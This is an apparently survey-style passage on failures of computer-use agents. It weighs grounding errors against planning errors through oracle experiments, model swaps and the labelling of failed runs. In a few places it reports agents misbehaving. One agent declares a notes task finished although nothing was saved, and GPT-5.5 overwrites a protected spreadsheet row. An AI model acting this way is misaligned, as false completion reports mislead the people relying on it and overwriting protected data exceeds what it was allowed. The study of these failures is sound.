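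Slow feedback can have a similar effect even when nothing else on the screen is moving. Shao and colleagues found that an application called cua reported a key press as successful before the operating system had finished drawing the result. The next screenshot still showed the old screen, and the agent had to plan from it.

### Actions repeated without effect

*DeLoop* (2026), a study of agents that call software tools, defines a loop as a repeated call with identical arguments that returns the same observation. *VLAA-GUI* (2026), which deals with agents that operate screens, separately counts repeated actions that produce no visible change and screens that keep coming back. A screen can keep coming back even if every action changes something, as when an agent opens and closes the same menu.

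Many different faults can start a loop. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) gives three examples of actions that do nothing: scrolling at the bottom of a page, clicking a field's label instead of the field, and typing before activating the field. The instruction "click the field first" would fix the typing failure, so it counts as a planning error under the tests. Clicking the label could be a grounding error or a target-selection error, depending on what the agent meant to click.

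Sometimes neither test finds a fault. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that had to choose an option from a dropdown. It opened the dropdown, but the tool that took the next screenshot closed it, and the agent kept reopening it. Opening the dropdown was the right step and the click landed in the right place, so an oracle would have got stuck too. The remedy was to fix the tool or find a route that avoided the dropdown.

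The repetition is a further mistake, because the agent failed to notice that its action wasn't working. If a run contains one missed tap followed by ten repeats, a label based on most of its steps would describe the repeats. The surrounding software often makes this worse. Shao and colleagues found defects in how 26 of the 40 applications they studied checked whether the agent was making progress.

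### What goes wrong in long tasks

*OSWORLD 2.0* describes five recurring kinds of failure in its long workflows. The table applies the two tests to an example of each.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the tests give |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and tracking information | New chat messages change the purchasing rules, but the agent keeps following the old ones | A planning error, though the plan was right when the agent made it |
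| Timing of perception and action | A pop-up moves before the agent clicks its close button | Depends on whether the oracle sees the live screen |
| Knowledge of a field and its workflows | A 3D model of a bracket looks plausible but has the wrong dimensions | A planning error, if anyone can specify the correct next step |
| Verification and reflection | The agent submits an expense claim with missing details | A planning error, because it skipped a check |
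| Losing track over a long task | Details from early receipts are missing from the final claim | A planning error, although the agent once had the information |

Four of the five count as planning errors because the term has come to cover any failure that isn't a missed click. They have little in common. The agent that loses details from a receipt needs better memory, while the one that builds the wrong bracket needs more knowledge of engineering drawings.

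The benchmark's developers conclude that agents mostly have the basic ability to operate an interface and write code. For example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both got well into the purchasing task. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a late approval. Agents spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

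This conclusion comes from reading trajectories, not from counting how many failures each kind caused. The agents could also avoid much of the clicking. GPT-5.5, for example, worked mainly through code and files, so its record is weak evidence that it clicks well. It failed one interactive puzzle because it could not reliably find the pieces and drag them into place.

### A missed click that looks like a bad plan

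Choi and colleagues describe an agent that had to stream a video in the VLC media player. It opened the correct dialog for entering the video's address, then misclicked the Play button. The dialog closed, but nothing played. The agent assumed that the video was playing and the task was complete.

The last visible error in this run is the agent's decision to stop. This was a planning error, because a correct instruction to reopen the dialog could have saved the run. But the agent had already made a grounding error when it missed a click, since an oracle would have pressed Play. The missed click led to a false belief about the screen, which led the agent to stop.

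Bu, Liu and colleagues measured how hard it is to recover from such a chain in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026). Human experts identified the action where each failed desktop run first went wrong. The researchers then replayed the run up to that mistake, added zero, one, three or five of the steps that followed, and let an agent take over. GPT-5.1 completed 23.4% of tasks when it took over right after the mistake and 11.2% when it did so five steps later. Qwen3-VL-Plus's completion rate fell from 55.1% to 33.5%. The researchers suggest that the later steps move the computer further from the goal and that the faulty history misleads the agent.

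Later screens do not necessarily correct the false belief. In short web tasks, Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave three open models false text at the first step and accurate observations after that. On tasks that normally took at least two steps, the models failed 97% to 100% of the time when their first click followed the false text.

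## Separating the two by holding one part fixed

A missed click can look like a bad plan, so reading a failed run often doesn't show which part of the agent was at fault. Researchers get firmer evidence by applying the two counterfactual tests to many tasks, replacing one part of the agent and keeping the other fixed. If a perfect executor raises the success rate by ten percentage points, poor grounding was lowering it by about that much.

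A true oracle requires a person to sit through every run, so many studies substitute a better model. Others remove components, as Zhou, Li and colleagues did with Mobile-Agent-RAG. The result is always an average, so it can't show why any particular run failed.

### A person in place of the grounding model

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) reported an early experiment of this kind in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*. In their web agent, SeeAct, GPT-4V looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words. The agent must then find the element the description refers to. They tried three automatic methods: searching the page's code for matching text, having GPT-4V choose from a list of elements, and having it choose among numbered boxes drawn on the screenshot. For the oracle, human annotators read each description and picked the element the model meant.

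On 90 tasks on live websites, SeeAct completed 51.1% with human grounding and 37.8% with the list, which was the best automatic method. The gap was wider on recorded pages, where the score is the share of correct steps. The paper's conclusion gives the recorded-page gap as 20 to 25 points, although the scores for its three sets of tasks differ by 20, 23 and 32 points.

The live results support a more modest claim than Zheng and colleagues' description of grounding as a major bottleneck. SeeAct failed 62% of the live tasks with the list and 49% when a person did the grounding, so human grounding prevented only about a fifth of the failures, or 12 tasks. The gap was larger on longer tasks, as one would expect if an early grounding error disrupts later steps.

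A human oracle may also make the planner look better than it is. If GPT-4V writes "click the search button" on a page with two search buttons, an annotator who understands the task will probably pick the useful one. The planner then gets credit for a decision the annotator made.

Zheng and colleagues examined 100 steps in which GPT-4V had described the right action but chosen the wrong numbered box. In 54% of them, the target had no box, and the model made up a label instead of answering "NA" as instructed. An agent can therefore invent something even after it has planned the step correctly.

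### What better grounding models changed

Several of the same researchers later built UGround, which finds elements from the screenshot alone. In *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it on ScreenSpot, where it located 73.3% of targets, compared with 53.4% for the earlier SeeClick and 16.2% for GPT-4.

The effect on a whole agent was smaller. On the recorded web tasks from the SeeAct study, GPT-4 chose the correct element in 42.3% of steps with the list and 44.8% with UGround. GPT-4o with a later version, UGround-V1-7B, reached 49.1%. Human grounding had given about 70% on a sample of the same tasks. The gap to human grounding shrank from about 27 points to 20, partly because of the newer planner. UGround worked without the page's code, which the list requires.

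Gou and colleagues also read 60 failures from each part of three benchmarks and found that planning errors were the main cause in all of them. But a person who clicked what the plans described scored 25 points higher than UGround, and the lead should not be so large if the plans were usually at fault. The human results come from only 30 tasks per set, which may explain some of this discrepancy. The annotators may also have found the right target despite a vague plan, since Gou and colleagues count a description as a planning error if it is too vague for a human evaluator to locate the target.

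A better grounding model sometimes helped a lot on live phone tasks. With GPT-4o as the planner, replacing UGround with UGround-V1-7B raised success on AndroidWorld from 32.8% to 44.0%, even though the two models differed by less than three points on ScreenSpot when given GPT-4o's descriptions. A phone task needs many correct taps in a row, so small differences per tap can add up. However, the 11-point gain on AndroidWorld represents only 13 tasks.

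### Telling the model what to do next

The reverse experiment supplies the correct decision and leaves the grounding to the model. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) introduced AndroidControl, a dataset well suited to this experiment. Its 20 annotators wrote down goals, such as setting an alarm for Saturday mornings, carried them out on a phone, and wrote an instruction for each action. A researcher can therefore test a model on the same screen with and without that instruction.

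Jin and colleagues did this with three models before training them further. The table shows "grounding accuracy", in per cent, on AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey.

| Model | AndroidControl, step described | AndroidControl, goal only | GUI-Odyssey, step described | GUI-Odyssey, goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.64 | 63.39 | 77.06 | 59.36 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 88.71 | 68.18 | 60.48 | 47.95 |
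| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 90.45 | 71.68 | 82.70 | 71.11 |

On AndroidControl, each model lost between 18 and 21 points without the description. The screens were identical and so no harder to read, but the model had to work out for itself which element to press. Half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors in the goal-only condition disappeared when it had the description, as did about two thirds of the other two models' errors.

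The metric therefore also counts errors in choosing the target. If the ramen agent deliberately taps "Directions", the metric records a miss even if the tap lands accurately. Under the strict definition from Choi and colleagues, this is not a grounding error. Gou and colleagues would call it a planning error, and the most frequent planning error in their sample was of this kind, with the agent giving a good description of the wrong element.

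Jin and colleagues later trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B to improve its grounding. Its accuracy on AndroidControl rose from 90.45% to 93.18% when it was given a description of the step, but only from 71.68% to 71.82% when it was given the goal alone. This also suggests that poor aim did not cause most of the errors in the goal-only condition, since better aim barely reduced them.

### Which steps count, and which answers

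Grounding accuracy covers only actions that need a point on the screen, such as clicks. It leaves out typing, opening an app by name and pressing the phone's back key, which is why UI-TARS-1.5-7B could score 90.45% on it while choosing the right type of action in only 73.88% of all steps. The definition also doesn't specify how to score a step where the recorded action is a click but the model types something instead. Counting it as a miss would add another kind of decision error to the metric, while excluding it could mean that the two conditions are measured on slightly different steps.

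Some of the lost points may not be errors, since tests on recorded screens also mark valid alternatives as wrong. For example, tapping a restaurant's photo may open the same page as tapping its name. The step description usually specifies which one to tap, but without it a model can choose the other and lose the point.

SeeAct shows how large this effect can be over a whole task. With human grounding, it completed 51.1% of tasks on live websites, but only 13.3% on recorded pages when every step had to match the recording. Part of that difference comes from real mistakes that the agent could correct on a live site, and the rest from valid routes that the recording didn't contain. The effect on a single step must be much smaller, but it lowers the goal-only scores more than the others and so exaggerates how much poor planning hurts performance.

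The step descriptions are also an imperfect oracle, because they may contain annotators' typos and grammatical mistakes. Studies also differ in how they tell the model about its earlier actions. *ScaleTrack* (2025) found that some earlier studies use the step descriptions for this even in the goal-only condition, which gives the model extra clues about the annotator's route. The *ScaleTrack* model got 86.6% of steps fully correct with the description and 77.9% without it. This drop is smaller than that of any of the three models in Jin and colleagues' test, but differences in setup could account for part of the difference.

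### Swapping planners and grounding models

Live benchmarks avoid the problem of recorded answers because they check only whether the agent completed the task. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) kept GPT-4o as the planner on OSWorld and changed the model that located the targets. *GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added results for two stronger OpenAI planners, o3 and GPT-5. The table combines the success rates from both papers, in per cent, with up to 100 steps unless marked.

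| Planner | Grounding model | OSWorld, original version | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None (GPT-4o gives the coordinates; step limit not listed) | 5.0 | – |
| GPT-4o | Aguvis-72B (15 steps) | 17.0 | – |
| GPT-4o | Jedi-7B (15 steps) | 22.7 | – |
| GPT-4o | Jedi-7B | 27.0 | – |
| o3 | None (o3 gives the coordinates) | 20.1 | 23.0 |
| o3 | Jedi-7B | – | 51.0 |
| o3 | GTA1-7B | 45.2 | 53.1 |
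| o3 | GTA1-32B | – | 55.4 |
| GPT-5 | GTA1-7B | – | 61.0 |
| GPT-5 | GTA1-32B | – | 63.4 |

Adding a separate grounding model more than quadrupled GPT-4o's score of 5%. It is fairly clear that GPT-4o's weak grounding had held it back. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) lists GPT-4o at 0.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro and Jedi-7B at 39.5%. An agent that rarely hits the right target will fail however well it plans, so GPT-4o's original 5% is weak evidence about its planning.

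Once grounding was reasonably accurate, improving it further helped less. Xie and colleagues found almost no difference between Jedi-3B and Jedi-7B on OSWorld (22.4% and 22.7%). With o3 as the planner, replacing Jedi-7B with GTA1-32B raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 39.5% to 63.6%, but success on OSWorld-Verified rose only from 51.0% to 55.4%. ScreenSpot-Pro's screens are much more crowded than those in most OSWorld tasks, so many of the targets that GTA1-32B could hit and Jedi-7B could not probably never came up.

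The planner then made the larger difference. With Jedi-7B for grounding, replacing GPT-4o with o3 as the planner raised the score from 27.0% to 51.0%, although the two figures come from different versions of the benchmark. Five systems in Yang and colleagues' comparison have scores on both versions, and their scores on the newer one differ by −0.7 to +7.9 points. Even if the version change accounted for 7.9 points of the gain, about 16 points would still come from the planner.

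Four of the results form a two-by-two comparison on the same version. GPT-5 beat o3 by 7.9 points with GTA1-7B and by 8.0 with GTA1-32B. The larger grounding model added 2.3 points with o3 and 2.4 with GPT-5. In this comparison, the gain from changing one part was almost the same whichever model was used for the other.

They don't on WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. The larger grounding model raised success from 47.9% to 51.2% with o3 and from 49.2% to 50.6% with GPT-5, so the best result with GPT-5 was slightly below the best with o3. Differences this small may be noise, since Xie and colleagues' repeated runs of a single agent had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.8 points.

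The swap also changes the judge, because Yang and colleagues' agent generates several possible actions at each step and uses the planner model to pick one. Some of GPT-5's advantage may therefore come from better judging. The effect is probably modest, since considering eight actions instead of one added just 1.8 points for o3 on the original OSWorld.

### Testing plans without carrying them out

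Another way to isolate planning is to remove execution. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models write plans made up of software tool calls, and another language model judges whether each plan would work. The benchmark has 4,209 cases in 22 fields. In 1,109 of them, the model writes the whole plan from the request alone. In another 900, it is given the first part of a run, including the results of earlier calls, and writes the next one to three actions. The remaining cases add irrelevant tools, break a tool the model needs, or make the task impossible.

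The table gives results for five of the 12 models as percentages. "Hallucination" here means the plan contains unsupported facts or made-up intermediate results.

| Model | Whole plan correct | Next actions correct | Hallucination in whole plans | Hallucination in next actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 77.4 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 80.1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 77.3 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
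| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 10.7 | 49.6 | 32.8 | 1.3 |

With no screen to click on, GPT-4o wrote far fewer correct plans than GPT-5, so the planner swaps on OSWorld probably measured a real difference in planning. Every model also did better and hallucinated less when it could see the results of earlier steps. That fits the idea that agents invent things when they plan too far ahead, but a whole plan is also longer, so a model has more chances to make something up.

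Hallucination was rarely the main problem. GPT-4o got 80.5% of its whole plans wrong but hallucinated in only 9.3%. It broke an explicit constraint in 43.7% and made a logical error, such as putting steps in an impossible order, in 36.4%. Strategic hallucinations in the narrow sense would make up only part of that 9.3%, and some hallucinations may instead be counted in the separate category for misunderstanding what a tool does.

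The conditions with altered tools come closer to testing whether models invent features. When Sun and colleagues made a task impossible by removing a tool, GPT-5 refused to plan it in 75% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16%. Irrelevant tools lowered GPT-5's share of correct whole plans from 77.3% to 55.4%, but its share of correct next actions fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether better plans lead to better results. They gave three models 200 tasks in each of two simulated environments and kept the executor the same. Each model wrote a plan, Gemini 3 Pro criticised it, and the model revised it. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, GPT-4o's share of correct plans rose from 35.0% to 65.5%, while the average reward for carrying out its plans rose from 0.56 to 0.63. The other two models also showed large gains in their plans and small gains in their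 results.

The difference may arise because the executor departs from the plan, or because it was already recovering from bad plans on its own. The critic may also have steered the models towards plans that a language-model judge scores highly. A plan's score is a poor guide to how much the plan will help the agent.

None of these plans involves a screen. A tool call names its function, so the executor never has to find a small icon, and the planner has a complete list of the available tools. A phone agent has to guess what lies behind a menu. Agents are most likely to invent a button in that situation, which the benchmark does not test.

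### Why the two effects do not add up

It is tempting to use such experiments to divide failures into shares, with so many points for planning and so many for grounding. Simple arithmetic already gets in the way. Suppose an agent chooses the right target with probability $p$ and hits a correctly chosen target with probability $g$. Its chance of getting the step right is

$$S = p\,g$$

If planning improves by $\Delta p$ and grounding by $\Delta g$, the total gain is

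$$\Delta S = g\,\Delta p + p\,\Delta g + \Delta p\,\Delta g$$

The last term can't be credited to either part alone. For example, an agent with hypothetical values of $p = 0.5$ and $g = 0.8$ gets 40% of steps right. Raising only $p$ to 0.7 adds 16 percentage points, and raising only $g$ to 0.9 adds 5. Raising both adds 23, which is 2 more than the separate gains combined, and those 2 points are the last term.

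Gou and colleagues' results on 500 steps from AndroidControl follow this pattern. GPT-4o with SeeClick got 41.8% of steps right when given only the goal. Replacing SeeClick with UGround added 6.6 points, describing the step added 11.0, and doing both added 20.6, which is 3.0 more than the sum of the separate gains. UGround therefore added 6.6 points without the step description and 9.6 with it. The extra 3 points are only 15 steps, but the results with GPT-4 as the planner show a similar excess of 4.0 points.

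The formula also wrongly assumes that $g$ stays the same when the planner changes. A better planner may describe the same target more clearly. Xie and colleagues rewrote the instructions in OSWorld-G, their grounding benchmark, so that nobody would need to know the software to follow them. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the "search settings" bar. The rewritten instructions raised GTA1-7B's accuracy on the same screens and targets from 55.1% to 67.7%. A swap experiment would count that gain as better planning, although it shows up as more accurate clicks.

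A planner's wording can also make grounding less accurate. On ScreenSpot, replacing short human instructions with GPT-4o's descriptions of the targets raised UGround's accuracy from 73.3% to 81.4%, but lowered that of the much stronger UGround-V1-72B from 89.4% to 84.5%. A likely reason is that the stronger model could already interpret the human instructions, so GPT-4o's descriptions added little and its occasional mistakes caused errors.

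Better planning also changes which targets the agent has to find. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the planner proposes several ways to reach a formatting option, including clicking a settings button and pressing Ctrl+H, which needs no grounding. A planner that knows the shortcut makes its grounding model look better by giving it less to do. A good plan can also make the grounding model look worse by getting the agent past the opening screens to a dense table or a tiny slider that a worse agent would never have reached.

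A bad plan can make good grounding useless. *Prune4Web* (2025) describes a web agent that shortens each page to the elements relevant to the planner's current intention. In one failed task, the planner didn't connect "sales" and "Springfield" with the right search fields, and the agent got stuck in a loop, adjusting the shortened page to suit the mistaken intention. A better grounding model could have raised the score on that task only if the planner had been better too.

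## Separating the two by labelling failed runs

To find out why a run failed, someone has to read the trajectory and identify the cause. *Agent S* (2024), a paper on an early desktop agent, sorted failures into planning, grounding and execution errors. Later studies disagree about which kind of error is most common. Some of the disagreement reflects differences between agents and tasks, but a good deal of it comes from how failures were labelled.

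### From a failed run to a label

Dong and colleagues set out a careful procedure in their July 2026 audit of benchmark scores. Their labellers first check that the run really failed, because the automatic checker that scores a benchmark can be wrong. They choose one of four verdicts:

- Genuine failure: the agent did not complete the task, and a human grader would also reject the result.
- Evaluator false negative: the agent completed the task, but the checker rejected it.
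- Broken task: the task was impossible, the reference answer was out of date, or the test environment blocked the agent.
- Unclear: the recorded evidence does not settle the matter.

The labeller assigns a cause only to genuine failures. For each one, the labeller looks for the earliest decisive error, meaning the first mistake that made the run fail. An early slip that the agent corrects does not count, and neither does a later symptom, even a conspicuous one. The labeller has to judge whether the agent could still have succeeded after each mistake. In Bu and colleagues' experiment, agents that took over right after a decisive error sometimes still completed the task, so whether an error is decisive can depend on the agent.

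The labeller then consults a codebook, a written list of categories with rules for borderline cases. Dong and colleagues adapted theirs from MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in systems of several cooperating agents. Their codebook has nine categories in three groups. Planning covers violated instructions, plans that loop and plans built on features that do not exist. Execution covers clicks on the wrong place or control, lost information and faulty tool commands. Verification covers stopping too soon, checking badly or not at all, and repeating an action that changes nothing.

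Finally, two or more people or models label the same runs independently, and the researchers measure how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead when one label is very common, so the usual measure is kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of runs on which the labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Suppose two labellers each call 85% of runs genuine failures and the rest benchmark errors. If they assigned these labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on $0.85^2 + 0.15^2$, or 74.5%, of runs. Actual agreement of 80% would give a kappa of only 0.22.

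### One run from start to finish

The following run is a constructed version of the ramen task. The checker looks for a new note containing the restaurant's name, finds none and marks the run as a failure.

1. The agent searches for "ramen" and opens a restaurant with 4.6 stars from 1,800 people.
2. It writes that it will open the reviews tab, but the tap lands on "Directions".
3. It notices the mistake, goes back and opens the reviews.
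4. It reads several reviews and drafts a summary in its reasoning.
5. It plans to save the draft with "Send to Notes" and opens the share menu, which has no such option.
6. It taps "Copy link" and writes that the summary is now in the notes app.
7. It opens the notes app, sees no new note, and pulls the list down to refresh it six times. Nothing changes.
8. It declares the task finished.

The labeller first checks whether the verdict is correct. Both apps worked, the task was possible, and the last screenshot shows no summary, so this is a genuine failure. If the agent had saved a good note under the restaurant's Japanese name and the checker accepted only the English one, the verdict would be an evaluator false negative.

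The earliest error, the missed tap at step 2, is a grounding error, but it was not decisive because the agent recovered. Opening the share menu at step 5 was an easy way to test a guess. The menu had no "Send to Notes" option, yet at step 6 the agent carried on as if it had used one. Under the codebook, the cause of the failure is a planning error, because the plan relied on a feature that did not exist.

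Labellers would all agree that the run failed, but they could reasonably label the error differently. One might call it a verification error, because at step 6 the agent also failed to check what its own tap had done. Another who skims the run might notice the six refreshes first and label it as repetition.

A run's label also depends on the study's rules. If labellers can assign several causes and count mistakes that the agent recovered from, they would label this run as having both a grounding error and a planning error. If they record only how runs end, they would label it as stopping too early.

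### The audit of 150 failures

Dong and colleagues took their 150 runs from public collections, 57 from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from four sets of web tasks. Each run came with the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model labelled all of them. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, and 30 on which they agreed. When the two groups agreed, their label was final. Otherwise, a majority vote decided, with each model and each group getting one vote. The other 46 runs kept the label that both models had chosen.

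Benchmark errors accounted for 23 of the 150 recorded failures (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these, the agent had completed the task. For example, one agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum, but the checker for WebArena, a set of web tasks, rejected the answer. The other seven runs had broken tasks, such as one that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery data. Another five runs were unclear, which left 122 genuine failures.

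The verdict was wrong in five of 23 WebArena runs and ten of 57 OSWorld runs, but in none of the 24 runs from WorkArena, a set of office tasks which are scored by checking database records directly. The audit covered only runs marked as failures, so it gives no estimate of how many runs were wrongly marked as successes.

In *MobileBench-OL*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people review the automatic verdicts on all 1,080 runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B on Chinese phone apps. Of the 541 runs marked as failures, 22 (4.1%) had succeeded, and of the 539 marked as successes, five (0.9%) had failed. These rates may understate how often the checker errs, because the researchers had refined its rules using runs by the same model.

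Researchers who skip this check will blame agents for some mistakes the agents did not make. In the audit, this could have affected up to 28 of the 150 runs, counting the unclear ones. The table shows the causes of the 122 genuine failures.

| Group | Cause | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: 43 (35.2%) | Plan goes in circles | 20 |
| | Violates the instructions | 18 |
| | Relies on a nonexistent feature | 5 |
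| Execution: 17 (13.9%) | Grounding | 9 |
| | Faulty tool command | 6 |
| | Loses earlier information | 2 |
| Verification: 48 (39.3%) | Repeats an action that changes nothing | 36 |
| | Stops too soon | 8 |
| | Checks badly or not at all | 4 |
| Other: 14 (11.5%) | Labels do not settle on one group | 8 |
| | Fits none of the groups | 6 |

Verification errors were the largest group, mostly because agents repeated actions that had no effect. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

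Verification errors' lead over planning errors is fragile, because repetition can belong to either group. Under the codebook, repetition is a planning error if the agent cannot think of an alternative, and a verification error if the agent has a workable plan but fails to notice that its action did nothing. The two kinds of repetition account for 56 of the 122 failures. If labellers had moved three of these from verification to planning, planning would have come first. The distinction depends on whether the agent could have thought of an alternative, which a trajectory often does not show.

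### The ranking changes with the definition

The audit found 43 strategic hallucinations and nine grounding errors if "strategic hallucination" covers every planning error. If the term covers only plans that rely on something invented, there were five, fewer than the grounding errors. People could therefore cite the audit to claim either that agents mostly fail by hallucinating plans or that they misclick more often than they invent features.

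The narrow ranking is based on 14 runs, split nine to five. A fair coin tossed 14 times would split at least that unevenly about 42% of the time, so these counts can't show which error is really more common. Five runs are 4.1% of all genuine failures (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 9.2%), and nine are 7.4% (3.9% to 13.4%). The intervals are calculated with the same method that the paper uses for its verdicts.

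The grounding category also includes accurate clicks on the wrong control, which the strict definition excludes. The paper doesn't report how many of the nine were such clicks. If five were, only four strict grounding errors would remain, one fewer than the number of invented features.

Together, the two errors explain only 14 of the 122 failures in this sample, or 11%. The sample has more web runs than desktop runs and no phone runs. The paper does not break down causes by benchmark, so readers cannot tell whether grounding errors were concentrated in desktop software.

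### How well the labellers agreed

The two models agreed on 92.7% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.71, but their kappa on causes was only 0.41. Of the 74 runs where they disagreed about the verdict or the cause, only around 11 involved the verdict, so most of their disagreements were about why a run had failed.

On the 104 runs that people also labelled, kappa was 0.59 between the two human groups, 0.19 to 0.32 between a human group and a model, and 0.36 across all four raters. A human group and a model still gave the same label in 76% to 82% of cases. These figures appear to refer to verdicts, and agreement on causes may well have been lower. But the 104 runs include every run on which the models disagreed, so agreement on a random sample would probably have been higher.

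The labellers also differed in how strict they were. On those 104 runs, Claude judged 7.7% of the benchmark's verdicts to be wrong, while one of the human groups judged 20.2% to be wrong.

The models' verdicts also depended on the screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed them, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 then found eight runs in which the checker had wrongly rejected a success, down from 14, and Claude found six, down from ten. Screenshots should matter even more for diagnosing a missed tap, because the labeller can learn little from the coordinates without seeing what was there.

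With agreement this low, a difference of a few runs between two causes is weak evidence that one is more common. The difference between 43 planning errors and nine grounding errors is large enough that it would remain even if many runs were relabelled, but relabelling a few could erase the difference between five and nine.

### Studies that reach other results

Choi and colleagues found much higher shares when they labelled runs by GPT-5.4 mini. On 316 OSWorld tasks without added memory, a language model labelled 82.6% as showing cognitive failure, 73.1% a misread screen, 67.1% hidden operation blindness and 27.5% grounding errors. Choi and colleagues call hidden operation blindness the dominant failure on OSWorld, although cognitive failure was more common.

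The four figures add up to about 250% because a run can have several labels. The labelling prompt also defines each figure as a percentage of all tasks, including successful ones. The agent succeeded at 18.3% of tasks, so if the judge followed the prompt, almost every failed run must have been labelled a cognitive failure. That category includes misunderstanding the goal, choosing the wrong step, assuming that a failed action worked and stopping early, so the label adds little information beyond the fact that the agent failed. By the same reasoning, grounding errors occurred in about a third of the failures.

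On WebForge, the same model made grounding errors in 70.0% of tasks, while hidden operation blindness fell to 8.0%. Choi and colleagues attribute the grounding errors to crowded pages with many small targets, and the drop in hidden operation blindness to web pages usually showing their controls openly. The sample was only 50 tasks, and the agent completed one of them.

*NaturalGAIA* also reports that agents fail mainly in carrying out actions. On its long tasks, which often span several apps, "operational errors" were the leading cause of failure for every setup, at 19% to 30%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, planning and reasoning errors made up 2.9%, and lack of knowledge 11.4%. The paper does not say who labelled the runs or what total the percentages are based on. The success rates imply 35 test tasks. One task would be 2.9% of that total and four would be 11.4%, so at least these two figures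 may be shares of all tasks.

Operational errors include missed taps, but also correct actions that arrive after the screen has changed, for example because a pop-up has appeared. The paper's own agent, Jarvis, taps elements by their number in the accessibility tree and never has to estimate coordinates, yet it still had an operational error rate of 20.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Imprecise aim can't explain most of those errors, but choosing the wrong element number or acting on an outdated screen could.

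Wu and colleagues labelled the first error in each of 51 failed runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B on phone tasks that take a person at least 20 steps.

| First error | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out or gets wrong a detail of a subtask | 15 | 29.4% |
| Visual grounding | 13 | 25.5% |
| Knows which function it needs but cannot find the way to it | 10 | 19.6% |
| Misunderstands the task or plans it badly | 9 | 17.6% |
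| Forgets a whole subtask | 4 | 7.8% |

Grounding comes second in this list. If the other four causes all count as planning errors, planning leads 38 to 13. The order therefore depends on how finely the codebook divides planning. The grounding category is also broad and includes misusing sliders, as when an agent that had to set a timer to 20 minutes could not find where to start the swipe.

Wu and colleagues started every task inside the relevant app because most of the agents they tested could not reliably open it, even when its icon was on the home screen. This made the comparison between agents fairer, but it also meant the study had little chance of recording an agent trying to open an app that does not exist.

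*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang et al., 2026) compares phone agents that use the screen with agents that type commands and never see it. Both attempted the same 103 AndroidWorld tasks, all of which can be solved with commands alone. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the failed runs using a rubric that the researchers had calibrated against two people. It could assign several labels to each run. The most common problem for both was failure to follow the task's specification, which appeared in 73% of the screen-based agents' failed runs and 87% of the command-line agents'.

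An agent that types commands can't miss a button, so at least that many of its failures had a cause other than bad aim. The higher figure does not mean that these agents ignore instructions more often. Some screen-based runs presumably fail only because of a missed tap, and without such runs every other cause makes up a larger share of the remaining failures. The two groups also ran on different models.

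Beyond that shared problem, the screen-based agents more often repeated steps or stopped too soon, while the command-line agents more often acted against their own reasoning or checked their work badly.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWeave*, chose tasks in a way that largely rules out grounding as the explanation. They took phone tasks made up of simpler ones that a trained model could already do reliably. On 42 of these combined tasks, the model succeeded only 9.2% of the time, compared with 83.7% on the other 211. It could evidently find the necessary buttons when it did the parts separately. Each failed run got one of five labels:

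- omitting a subgoal;
- acting on the wrong object;
- carrying over the wrong value;
- stopping early;
- "transition failure".

None of these is a grounding error. That suits the question He and colleagues were asking, but it means the labels cannot be used to measure how often agents miss a target.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies. A dash means that the information is not available.

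| Study | Runs or tasks | Agent | Labeller | Rule | Main shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 122 genuine failures on web and desktop | Public runs by several agents | Two models, with people reviewing 104 of the original 150 runs | One label, earliest decisive error | Verification 39.3%, planning 35.2%, execution 13.9% (grounding 7.4%) |
| Choi and colleagues, OSWorld | 316 desktop tasks | GPT-5.4 mini | One model | Every label that applies | Cognitive 82.6%, misread screen 73.1%, hidden operation 67.1%, grounding 27.5% |
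| Choi and colleagues, WebForge | 50 web tasks | GPT-5.4 mini | One model | Every label that applies | Grounding 70.0%, hidden operation 8.0% |
| *NaturalGAIA* | Long tasks, often across apps | Several, including Gemini and Claude models | – | – | Operational 19–30% |
| Wu and colleagues | 51 failures on long phone tasks | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | The researchers | One label, first error | Wrong or missing detail 29.4%, grounding 25.5% |
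| Gu and colleagues | Failures on 103 phone tasks | Screen-based and command-line agents | One model, calibrated against two people | Every label that applies | Specification not followed: 73% on screen, 87% by command |
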